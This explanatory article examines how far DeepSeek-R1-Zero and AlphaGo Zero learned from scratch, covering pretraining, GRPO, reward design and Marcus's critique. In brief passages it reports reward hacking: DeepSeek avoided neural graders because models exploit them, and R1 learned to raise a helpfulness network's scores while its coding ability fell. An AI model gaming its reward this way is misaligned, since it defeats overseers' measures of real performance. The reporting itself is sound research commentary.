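# How much of a blank slate was DeepSeek-R1-Zero?

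## What does "zero" mean in the two systems' names?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It writes out a long stretch of reasoning before answering questions in mathematics, programming and science. It learned to do this by trial and error. In this phase of training, DeepSeek rewarded correct answers and supplied no worked solutions to imitate. The name recalls AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that the AI laboratory DeepMind presented in October 2017. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and learned by playing against itself. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

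DeepMind's researchers described AlphaGo Zero as learning *tabula rasa*, Latin for "blank slate", meaning without knowledge taken from people. The phrase fits R1-Zero poorly, because DeepSeek built R1-Zero from a model it had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of web pages and e-books, most of it human writing.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. After "The capital of France is", the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make "Paris" more probable, and it repeats this process trillions of times. Tie (2025) notes in *Large Language Models Post-training*,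 a survey of the field, that any text can be used, without labels or annotations.

The result is the base model, which only continues text. Given an exam question, it may write a solution or more exam questions, since the web contains pages of both kinds.

Developers then usually take two steps, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. For "What is 17 × 6?", somebody writes out "ten sixes are 60, seven sixes are 42, so 102", and training makes exactly those words more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable.

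An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so 102 scores 1 and anything else scores 0. A muddled calculation that happens to reach 102 scores the same as a clean one. A program called the verifier assigns the score. For arithmetic, it compares the answer with a stored key, and for code, it runs the submission against a set of tests. The working that the model writes before its answer, such as "ten sixes are 60", is its chain of thought.

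Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the learner's opponent is a copy of itself. A Go program, for example, plays both sides, the rules determine the winner, and the program uses the result to adjust how it chooses moves. Nobody has to supply opponents, exercises or correct answers.

Fine-tuning trains a model on text from outside, while reinforcement learning trains it on text it generates itself. The reward can therefore only strengthen something the model already writes at least occasionally, which depends on the weights it starts with.

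### The two claims

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in *Nature*, describes AlphaGo Zero's algorithm as working "without human data, guidance, or domain knowledge beyond game rules". Earlier versions of AlphaGo first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved through self-play. AlphaGo Zero skipped the imitation and started from random weights. DeepMind's announcement for general readers, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), says that the starting network "knows nothing about the game of Go".

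*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, still calls the method "truly learning from scratch". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected early on to the claim that the system was a blank slate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he granted that the program needed no library of human games, but argued that DeepMind's programmers had built a good deal of structure into it by hand, including its method of searching through possible moves.

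*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, instead reports that DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. A supplementary section adds that this let the model explore ways of reasoning "independent of human priors".

In that phrase, "human priors" plausibly means the human-written answers used as targets in conventional fine-tuning, which is the subject of the section. The researchers have just complained that such answers make poor targets because people tend to leave out the moments where they reflect and check. Taken literally, the phrase is false. In the preceding section of the same supplement, the researchers disclose that the pretraining text was rich in mathematics and code, and that the base model had therefore been exposed to "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". They credit this exposure with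 giving the model plausible candidate solutions for reinforcement learning to choose among.

Both teams had much the same motive. Silver and colleagues worried that expert data may limit a system trained to copy it. DeepSeek's researchers likewise held that human examples limit a model's performance and keep it from finding better, less human ways to reach an answer. So each team removed a step of imitation from training, though the amount of human material this eliminated differed between the two systems.

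AlphaGo used human games only to learn to imitate expert moves, so AlphaGo Zero, which dropped that step, trained on no human games. A language model imitates people in both pretraining and fine-tuning, but pretraining uses far more data. For R1, the more polished sibling of R1-Zero, DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens in pretraining and thousands of examples in the first round of fine-tuning. R1-Zero had the same pretraining but skipped that fine-tuning.

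This is still a real result, because many developers had assumed that a model needs human demonstrations of careful reasoning before reinforcement learning can work, and R1-Zero showed otherwise. Researchers quickly adopted the method, calling it "zero-RL" or "R1-Zero-like training". *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), a critical study of the method, defines it as reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, without supervised fine-tuning first. In that usage, "zero" means no demonstrations after pretraining.

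### Where the two meanings run together

Specialists have confused the two meanings of "zero" in print. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 300 papers, says that DeepSeek's team trained R1 "entirely with RL from a randomly initialized base".

R1-Zero was built on DeepSeek-V3-Base, a fully pretrained model. R1, unlike R1-Zero, also went through supervised fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's reasoning, describes the first phase of R1's training as fine-tuning on a large collection of chains of thought, some of them written by R1-Zero and corrected by human annotators.

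Tie makes a similar slip about R1-Zero itself, describing it as the product of reinforcement learning "from an untrained base model". A charitable reader could take "untrained" to mean "not yet fine-tuned", especially as the survey's introduction clearly separates pretraining from post-training. "Randomly initialized" has a fixed technical meaning that rules out a similarly charitable reading.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score at the start of reinforcement learning shows that it did not begin with random weights. According to DeepSeek's paper, the model could already solve 15.6% of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for school students. A network with random weights would have produced unrelated tokens and scored zero or close to it.

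Besides leaving out the largest human contribution, Tie's survey adds one that didn't exist. It describes DeepSeek-R1 as using a reward model that grades each step of the reasoning and was fitted to human-annotated solutions. DeepSeek's researchers report that they used no neural reward model on reasoning tasks, because a model under training learns to exploit such graders. Tie also calls R1-Zero's method a "cold-start approach", but in DeepSeek's paper "cold-start data" means the example solutions that R1 received and R1-Zero did not.

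Scientific American's September 2025 news story *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* got this right. It explained that DeepSeek rewarded correct answers, whereas others had taught models to follow human-selected examples, and it mentioned that the base model had learned from the web.

### Five places where a human prior can sit

A human prior, in the sense used from here on, is anything a system has from people before or during training. It helps to sort these by where they enter, and Marcus offers a precedent. He wrote cognition as a function of four variables:

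cognition = f(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate formats of representation, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. In a true blank slate, *r* and *k* would be zero, *a* would be minimal (for example, a rule for adjusting weights after a reward), and the rest would come from experience. He argued that *a*, *r* and *k* were all nonzero in AlphaGo Zero.

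The scheme needs some adjustment for language models. A Go program generates its own experience through self-play, but a language model's experience is largely human writing, and people also choose its exercises and mark its answers. Its *e* can therefore be as full of human priors as its *k*. The division between *e* and *k* also depends on the starting point. Pretraining counts as experience if the starting point is random weights, and as built-in knowledge if it is the beginning of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's use of "zero" is based on the second starting point.

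Five layers cover the ground for both systems:

| Layer | AlphaGo Zero | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Random | Pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens |
| Choice of tasks | One game, with positions that arise in self-play | Mathematics, coding and logic questions that DeepSeek selected |
| Reward and answer keys | The winner under the rules of Go | A match with a known answer or a pass on software tests, plus credit for correct format |
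| Medium and format of the output | Moves on a 19 × 19 board | Text, with the reasoning inside prescribed tags |
| Architecture and algorithm | A network shaped to the board, plus a hand-built search procedure | A general-purpose text network, plus a rule that grades sampled answers against one another |

No system is blank in all five layers. Marcus concludes from the No Free Lunch theorem that *a* can never be zero, because every learning algorithm favours some kinds of generalisation over others and somebody has to pick one. Some of these choices are tiny. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the paper on AlphaGo Zero's successor AlphaZero, lists as domain knowledge the typical number of legal moves in each game, which set how much randomness the program used when exploring. That is strictly speaking a human prior, but it shouldn't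 be given the same weight as a large sample of the written web. A useful answer to "how tabula rasa?" has to cover both which layers were blank and how much the others held.

DeepSeek's researchers conclude that the key to unlocking a pretrained model's potential is hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, rather than large-scale human annotation. People prepared the questions and the verifier, so two of the layers, the choice of tasks and the reward, were filled.

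Developers can remove one kind of starting input and keep the others. DeepMind (2020) published a chart of its game programs from AlphaGo to MuZero that shows the inputs shrinking as human data, domain knowledge and finally the known rules are removed. MuZero, the last program in the chart, learns its own model of how a game behaves. Among language models, *Absolute Zero* (2025) relies less on supplied tasks than R1-Zero does. Its model invents its own programming exercises and checks them by running the code, so nobody has to collect a set of questions. But the published algorithm requires a "pretrained base LLM" (large language model), so it starts from pretrained weights, as R1-Zero does.

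In this scheme, AlphaGo Zero's layer of starting weights contained no human input, whereas R1-Zero had no layer from which human input was completely removed. DeepSeek skipped fine-tuning on demonstrations, which would have added more human examples to the starting weights, but kept everything the model had learned in pretraining.

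## What did AlphaGo Zero start with?

AlphaGo Zero started with random weights, the rules of Go, and DeepMind's search and training procedure. These included a good deal of human design, but no examples of good moves or advice about strategy.

### The training loop

The program combines a neural network, which evaluates a position in one pass, with a search, which tries possible continuations. For a board position *s*, the network outputs a list of probabilities, *p*, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing. It also outputs a number, *v*, which is a forecast of the result for the player about to move, from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). Both outputs are arbitrary when the network's weights are random.

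Before every move, AlphaGo Zero runs a Monte Carlo tree search. The name comes from older programs, which judged a position by playing random games from it to the end. *Learning to Play* points out that AlphaGo Zero plays no random games and instead judges positions mostly by its network's forecast.

During training, each search consisted of 1,600 simulations. A simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search uses the forecast to update the average value of every move along the line. At each step, the simulation follows the move *a* with the highest total of

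Q(s, a) + c_puct · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q is the average forecast from earlier simulations that tried the move, N is the number of those simulations, and P is the probability the network gave the move. The sum under the root counts the visits to all moves in that position, and c_puct is a constant that controls how widely the search explores. An untried move has no forecasts to average, so P largely determines how soon a simulation tries it. Each visit to the move then shrinks the second term, and after many visits Q matters most.

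Suppose the network gives a capturing move a probability of 40%, but a strong reply would trap the capturing stones. After a few simulations reach that reply, the move's average drops and the search runs its remaining simulations on other moves. The visit counts therefore reflect consequences several moves ahead that the network's initial estimate missed. The program turns these counts into a new list of probabilities, π, so that a move with 800 of 1,600 visits gets 50%.

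In self-play, the program runs these searches for both sides. For the first 30 moves, it picks each move with probability proportional to its visit count, which keeps the games varied. After that, it plays the most-visited move. It also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities for the current position, so that the search may try any move. When the game ends, the program labels each position with *z*, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.

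Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the loss that Silver and colleagues give in their *Nature* paper:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

- (z − v)² is the squared error of the forecast. If the network output 0.2 and the player won, the error is 0.64. If the player lost, it is 1.44.
- −πᵀ log p is the cross-entropy between the search's probabilities and the network's. Take a position with three moves, where the search arrives at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the network had output 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The cross-entropy is then about 1.39, and it falls to its minimum of about 0.80 when the network's output matches the search's.
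- c‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights multiplied by a small constant, 0.0001. It discourages large weights, which helps to keep the network from memorising its training games.

The trained network gives the next search better starting probabilities and forecasts, so the search produces stronger moves, which become the next training targets. The loop can start from noise because the rules of Go determine a winner even when the moves are random. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far. If it won more than 55% of them, it took over generating the training games.

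### Scale and results

The first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games, at roughly 0.4 seconds of search per move. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for several months before beating Lee Sedol. The 100–0 match had the same two-hour time limits as Lee Sedol's match in Seoul. AlphaGo Zero ran on four of Google's specialised AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

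For a second run, DeepMind doubled the number of main blocks in the network, started again from random weights and trained for about 40 days, across 29 million games. The researchers then held a tournament and computed Elo ratings, which measure relative strength. A lead of 200 points corresponds to a 75% chance of winning.

| Program | Human games in training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | No | 5,185 |
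| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Silver and Hassabis say the new method is more powerful because it is "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". But the match doesn't show whether learning from human games holds a Go program back, because Master also differed from Zero in using hand-made input features and fast simulated games.

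### What people supplied

Silver and colleagues list AlphaGo Zero's domain knowledge, which they define as whatever someone would have to replace before the program could learn a different game. The list contains the rules, the scoring method, the board's grid and its symmetries. It leaves out the search algorithm and the tuned settings, which are not facts about Go but are still human priors.

Besides governing the games, the rules of Go give AlphaGo Zero's search a perfect simulator, which supplies the legal moves and the position that follows from each imagined move. The researchers chose Tromp-Taylor scoring for self-play because the usual human conventions give no clear score when a game stops before the players have settled their borders. They used Chinese rules in matches against other programs.

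The network receives the board as a stack of 17 grids, each 19 × 19. Eight mark the current player's stones in the present position and the seven before it, eight do the same for the opponent, and one shows which colour is to move. The network needs the history because Go forbids certain repetitions, and it needs the colour because White receives compensation points for moving second. Earlier versions of AlphaGo also had inputs that the programmers designed from their knowledge of Go.

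A Go position keeps its meaning when the board is rotated or reflected. DeepMind used this to turn every training position into eight, and the search evaluated positions in a random orientation. What the network learned in one corner therefore applied to the other three without further games.

The network is convolutional, meaning it applies the same small pattern detectors, each three points by three, all over the board. A shape that it learns to recognise in one place is therefore easier to recognise elsewhere. DeepMind took the design from image recognition, and compared it with alternatives by training four networks on the same fixed set of self-play games. Switching from AlphaGo Lee's older convolutional design to a "residual" one, in which shortcuts carry information past groups of layers, added over 600 Elo points. Merging the separate networks for moves and forecasts into one added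 roughly 600 more.

DeepMind also built in the search, but removed Go-specific rules of thumb from it. For instance, all earlier programs excluded moves that fill in a player's own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. AlphaGo Zero's search allowed these moves, so the program had to learn that they are usually bad.

Finally, the researchers tuned the search settings automatically, using a network from a preliminary run. For the 40-day run, they tuned the settings again using the network from the three-day run. Both runs started with random weights, but their search settings depended on earlier training.

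### Marcus's objection

Marcus's case against the blank slate rests mainly on this built-in machinery. Besides the tree search, he points to the convolutional layers, the treatment of symmetry, the board and the rules. He also notes that most of the paper's authors knew Go well and that one, Fan Hui, had been European champion four times. This point is weaker, because the authors' expertise matters only where it entered the program.

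Marcus compared AlphaGo Zero with an earlier DeepMind system that learned to play Atari video games. That system received the pixels on the screen, the score and the possible joystick actions. It had no built-in rules, no game-specific data augmentation and no tree search, so it was closer to a blank slate. Marcus assumed that it could not have played top-level Go without changes, and inferred that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to the structure that the Atari system lacked. He also suspected that DeepMind had tried the Atari system on Go and had not reported the failure, but he offered no evidence.

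The comparison is hypothetical, but DeepMind's measurements support the conclusion. Without search, the 40-day network dropped from 5,185 to 3,055 points, below even AlphaGo Fan. That drop measures only what search contributed during play, and the network had also learned from search results throughout training. *When Search Teaches Style* (2025), a paper on AlphaZero-type systems, describes search as teacher, data generator and player at once, so a win rate alone isn't enough to attribute an improvement to any one of these roles.

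Marcus also thought the built-in parts were in some ways more specialised than anything people are born with. A person can play on a board of another size, or try to lose on purpose, without relearning the game. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019), a review of contests between people and game programs, picks out his related point that people can learn both the rules of a game and the idea of searching through moves, whereas AlphaGo Zero could learn neither.

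He was right that AlphaGo Zero was not literally a blank slate. DeepMind's narrower claim, that the program used no knowledge of Go beyond the rules, is easier to defend, because the symmetries follow from the rules and neither tree search nor convolution indicates where to put a stone. The disagreement is largely about whether "knowledge" means facts about good play or any structure that makes good play easier to learn.

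### What AlphaZero and MuZero removed

DeepMind's later programs tested how much of this structure was necessary. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* reports that AlphaZero, which also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess), made no use of symmetry, even for Go. Marcus took the lack of symmetry methods in the chess version as a sign of human knowledge at work, since chess has no such symmetry, but DeepMind had not left them out only for chess.

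Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that AlphaZero still won 61% of its games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. The symmetries had therefore saved training data but were not essential. Both programs trained for 700,000 steps, but AlphaZero processed twice as many positions per step and its Go training took 13 days on thousands of chips, so the match did not compare their efficiency on equal terms.

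The same paper gives some evidence that the network did not have to fit Go closely. Convolution suits Go because local patterns mean much the same anywhere on the board. It suits chess less well, because a pawn's options depend on its row and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. AlphaZero still used the same network design for chess, and in 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, it won 155 and lost 6. DeepMind also kept almost all the settings the same across the three games, apart from the exploration noise and the schedule for the size of weight updates.

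However, AlphaZero's programmers did encode the rules in more detail. The input had 119 grids for chess and 362 for shogi, compared with 17 for Go, because it had to include details such as castling rights, repetitions and captured pieces.

MuZero went further by replacing the rules within its search with a learned model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) lists three ways AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero had used the rules during search: to work out the position after a move, to list the legal moves, and to recognise the end of a game. The learned model replaces all three. One part of MuZero's network converts the board into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second part computes the next state from that state and an imagined move. A third computes move probabilities and a forecast from each state, much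 as AlphaZero's network does from a board. Training pushes these outputs towards the search's choices and the actual results, but doesn't require a hidden state to correspond to a real board.

In Go, MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength. It also learned 57 Atari games. Marcus had also predicted that a system for both board games and video games would need a broader set of built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's earlier systems. MuZero needed fewer facts about each game, but it needed an extra component to learn how a game unfolds.

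"Without the rules" is also a slight overstatement. The game environment still gave MuZero the legal moves in the actual position, though not in the hypothetical positions in its search, and reported who had won. The programmers still chose how to present each game to the network.

MuZero addresses only half of the point that Canaan and colleagues single out, because it kept the tree search and closely followed AlphaZero's network design. It learned how a game works, but its programmers still supplied the idea of searching through moves. Search still mattered a great deal. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) report in *MuZero* that the program gained more than 1,000 Elo points in Go when its search time rose from a tenth of a second to 50 seconds per move. Search also helped with learning. In the 2019 paper's tests on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, a variant with a different training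 objective and no search learned more slowly than MuZero and finished with a much lower score.

Human knowledge of Go can still save computation. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, a self-play program that needed about one-fiftieth of the computation of comparable methods. Much of the saving came from general improvements, but techniques specific to Go added to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes one of KataGo's hand-made inputs, which marks stones that a player could capture in a "ladder", a zigzag chase that can run across the whole board.

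### What self-play taught the program

AlphaGo Zero had no such input and learned ladders surprisingly late in training, although they are among the first things human beginners learn. One plausible reason is that whether a ladder works can depend on a stone on the far side of the board, while the network's pattern detectors are local and the search has to look many moves ahead.

The program learned other things in an order that a Go teacher would recognise. After three hours, it concentrated on capturing stones, as beginners do. By 19 hours, its games showed the basics of keeping groups alive, building influence and surrounding territory. Silver and colleagues describe a game played at 70 hours as balanced, with several battles at once, and White won it by half a point.

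The program also rediscovered *joseki*, the standard sequences that professionals play in the corners. Five common ones appeared during self-play. At 10 hours, the corner sequence it played most often was a weak one. At 47 hours, it was the "3-3 invasion", which is common among professionals. The program later switched to a new variation of that invasion, and it eventually favoured variations that people had not known. AlphaZero likewise arrived at common human chess openings without seeing any human games, and *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that its network contains human chess concepts.

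DeepMind also compared AlphaGo Zero's moves with those of professionals. After three days of self-play, the network's top choice matched the professional's move in 49.0% of positions. A network of the same design trained on human games matched 54.3%, but AlphaGo Zero had become the stronger player within 24 hours. It was also better at predicting who would win professional games.

Almost half of AlphaGo Zero's top choices matched professional moves. Some human habits in Go are evidently just good play, which a learner can discover without copying anyone. Researchers could conclude this because they knew that the training included no human games. With DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a human-like habit could come either from learning to solve the problems or from the text in pretraining.

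## How was DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained, and what was left out?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero got much less guidance during training than AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero's search gave it a target for every move, whereas R1-Zero received a score only after finishing an answer, which could run to thousands of tokens. DeepSeek's researchers also tried a tree search but dropped it when it failed.

### One training step

Each training step uses 32 questions. DeepSeek places every question in a template, a short text that introduces a conversation between a user and an assistant. The model continues this text 16 times per question, producing 512 answers per step. The 16 answers differ because the model draws each token at random from the probabilities it computes.

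The verifier then scores each answer, for example giving 1 for a correct mathematical result and 0 otherwise. A separate format reward checks that the reasoning is between the prescribed tags, and DeepSeek adds the two rewards.

The algorithm that turns these scores into an update is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO ("policy" is the usual word in reinforcement learning for the learner's way of choosing what to do). GRPO compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. *DeepSeek-R1* defines the advantage of answer *i* as

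Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the answer's reward, G is the size of the group (16), and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and all 16 follow the format, so the format reward is the same for each and cancels out. The mean accuracy reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The update then raises the probability of the four right answers and lowers that of the twelve wrong ones.

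The same formula gives a rare success much more weight than a common one:

| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from that question. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for *Nature*, makes this point in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* and concludes that DeepSeek had to start with a model that was already decent at guessing. The arithmetic supports him. A model that solves a question 15.6% of the time has about a 93% chance of getting at least one right answer in 16 attempts. At a success rate of 1%, that chance falls to 15%, and at 0.1% it is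 below 2%.

The full objective, which training tries to maximise, is

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ ( min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ) − β D_KL ) ]

The E stands for an average over questions and sampled answers. The other parts work as follows:

- ρᵢ is the probability that the current model gives to answer *i*, divided by the probability under the model that wrote it. The two models can differ because DeepSeek generates 8,192 answers at a time and spreads them over 16 steps, updating the model after each.
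- The clip limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. If ε were 0.2, the objective would stop rewarding an increase in a right answer's probability once it reached 20%.
- D_KL is the KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from a reference copy of itself. With r as the reference copy's probability for the answer divided by the current model's, DeepSeek computes it as r − log r − 1, which is zero when the two agree. The coefficient β was only 0.001.

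Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. Kambhampati objects that a dead end in a right answer is therefore reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem, and he finds it strange to train on outcomes alone and conclude that the model has learned something about the process. Over many samples, however, helpful steps should be reinforced on balance because they should appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones. This is a slow and noisy way to identify which steps matter, and harmless padding can remain.

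Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older alternative to GRPO, is designed to be more precise. It trains a second network, usually about as large as the first, to predict the eventual reward from a partly written answer, much as AlphaGo Zero's network predicts the winner from an unfinished game. DeepSeek's researchers argue that such predictions are especially hard for long reasoning, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. They compared the two algorithms on mathematics problems using a smaller model. With a common default setting, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO, but it came close after careful tuning. R1-Zero's success therefore probably doesn't depend on GRPO in particular, though using GRPO meant that DeepSeek didn't have to train a second large network.

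### The run and its results

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, in which the model produced about 5.3 million answers, close to the 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. Every 400 steps, the researchers replaced the reference copy with the latest model, so the KL penalty discouraged sudden changes but let the model drift far from its starting point. At step 8,200, they doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped.

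The run used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours. In the supplement to the paper's *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek estimates the cost at $202,000, based on 101,000 chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 each. The estimate excludes the pretraining of the base model.

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The average competitor scored 37.8%. The January 2025 version of the paper reported 71.0% for R1-Zero, a figure that many early commentaries repeat. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised the score to 86.7%.

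Most of the later improvement was on difficult problems. On MATH, a set of competition questions in five levels of difficulty, R1-Zero quickly reached 90–95% accuracy on the three easiest levels and stayed there. On the hardest level, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 90% during training.

The model did not improve at everything. On IF-Eval, which measures whether a model obeys explicit instructions such as a limit on the number of sentences, the base model scored 58.6% and R1-Zero scored 46.6%. This is roughly what one would expect, because the reward did not depend on following instructions beyond the required format.

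### What people supplied at this stage

The template describes an assistant that first reasons and then answers, each in its own tags. DeepSeek's researchers deliberately limited it to this structure and did not ask the model to reflect or use any particular strategy, because they wanted to see what would develop without such prompting. The template still contains one substantial piece of human advice, to work the problem out before answering. The format reward enforces the layout, but it stops affecting training on a question once all 16 answers comply, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward.

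People also chose the questions. DeepSeek's supplement lists four sets of reasoning prompts, all in Chinese or English:

| Subject | Prompts | Material | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Exam and competition questions, up to international olympiads | Match with a reference answer |
| Coding | 17,000 | Programming contest problems and bugs from real software projects | Results of software tests |
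| Science | 22,000 | Multiple-choice questions, mostly in chemistry and biology | Choice of the right option |
| Logic | 15,000 | Brain teasers from the web and computer-generated puzzles | Choice of an option, or a number |

DeepSeek needed problems that could be marked automatically. It left out mathematical proofs, for example, because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct. R1-Zero therefore trained on mathematics problems whose answers were numbers or formulas.

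A lucky guess on a multiple-choice question earns the same reward as sound reasoning. A model that guesses blindly among four options will get 4 out of 16 right on average, and GRPO will then assign the same +1.73 and −0.58 as in the worked example. Training favours reasoning only over many questions, where reasoning succeeds more often than guessing.

The answer keys and tests carry much less information than full solutions would. A key might contain only the number 5, where a textbook would have a page of working. But the keys and tests are still human knowledge of a kind that AlphaGo Zero never needed, because the rules of Go determine who has won any game. There is no comparable rule for checking the answer to an arbitrary chemistry question, so somebody has to know the answer already.

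DeepSeek's researchers still had good reason to rely on answer keys and tests. When they later trained R1 partly with a neural network that scored helpfulness, the model learned to get higher scores from the network while its performance on programming contest problems fell.

DeepSeek's figures for the amount of training data are inconsistent. The four sets add up to about 80,000 prompts. But training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or 332,800 questions counting repeats. The researchers say that this corresponds to 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 prompts. With 80,000, the model would have gone through the data more than four times. The description of the coding set is also inconsistent, because the accompanying text counts 8,000 bug-fixing problems on top of the 17,000, but including them barely narrows the gap. Adding the prompts on helpfulness and harmlessness,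 which DeepSeek used only for R1, would not close it either. R1-Zero may have trained on a larger collection than the one listed. The amount of human-made exercise material is uncertain by a factor of about two and a half.

### The case against demonstrations

DeepSeek hypothesized that human reasoning patterns limit exploration. This could plausibly happen because fine-tuning on an example makes the alternatives to it less probable. If a model has learned to start every geometry problem by setting up coordinates, it may almost never try a proof by symmetry. Reinforcement learning would then have few or no such proofs to reward, so the model might never learn to use symmetry even where it works better.

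In the supplement, the researchers make the claim more strongly, saying they "demonstrate" that supervised fine-tuning may impede exploration. To demonstrate this, they would need two otherwise identical runs from the same base model, one of them preceded by fine-tuning on human solutions, but they report no such pair. The closest comparison is between R1-Zero and R1, for which DeepSeek published results at each stage of training.

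R1-Zero generated much of R1's cold-start data. DeepSeek sampled several of R1-Zero's answers to each prompt and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote further examples in the same style, and people checked the results. The researchers say their motive was mainly "product-driven", as they wanted reasoning that users would find pleasant to read.

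The intermediate models are called Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. The coding columns below show results on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | Coding, medium | Coding, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 77.9% | 58.8% | 17.1% |
| Dev1 | Base model fine-tuned on the cold-start examples | 59.0% | 73.3% | 23.2% |
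| Dev2 | Dev1 plus reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | 74.0% | 81.8% | 30.4% |
| Dev3 | Base model fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 81.4% | 33.2% |
| R1 | Dev3 plus reinforcement learning on reasoning and general tasks | 79.8% | 83.5% | 34.4% |

The mathematics results are fairly consistent with DeepSeek's hypothesis. Dev2, which resembles R1-Zero except that it was trained on demonstrations first, scored about four points lower than R1-Zero on AIME. Even the finished R1 scored only about two points higher than R1-Zero. On the 2024 Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad, R1-Zero beat R1 by 88.1% to 78.8%. It also scored higher on a set of PhD-level science questions, by 75.8% to 71.5%.

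Coding gives the opposite result. R1 solved twice as large a share of the hard problems as R1-Zero did, and Dev1 had already overtaken R1-Zero before any reinforcement learning of its own. The gap seems to come from R1-Zero's ability to solve hard problems rather than from how it presented its code. Although it scored poorly for following instructions, it solved 98.1% of the easy problems, where bad presentation would have lowered its score just as much.

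So the table doesn't support a general claim that demonstrations hold a model back. It doesn't refute the claim about *human* demonstrations either, because R1's examples derived from R1-Zero's own exploration. R1 also had far more practice at code than R1-Zero, because its second round of fine-tuning included about 211,000 coding examples. Unlike R1-Zero's, its reinforcement learning rewarded keeping to one language, which DeepSeek found slightly lowers performance.

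To make Dev3, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it by imitation alone. Dev3 matched or beat Dev2 on AIME and on hard coding problems, so imitation can evidently produce strong reasoning if the examples are good. However, about 600,000 of the examples were correct solutions written by the model from the previous stage, so reinforcement learning was still needed to produce them.

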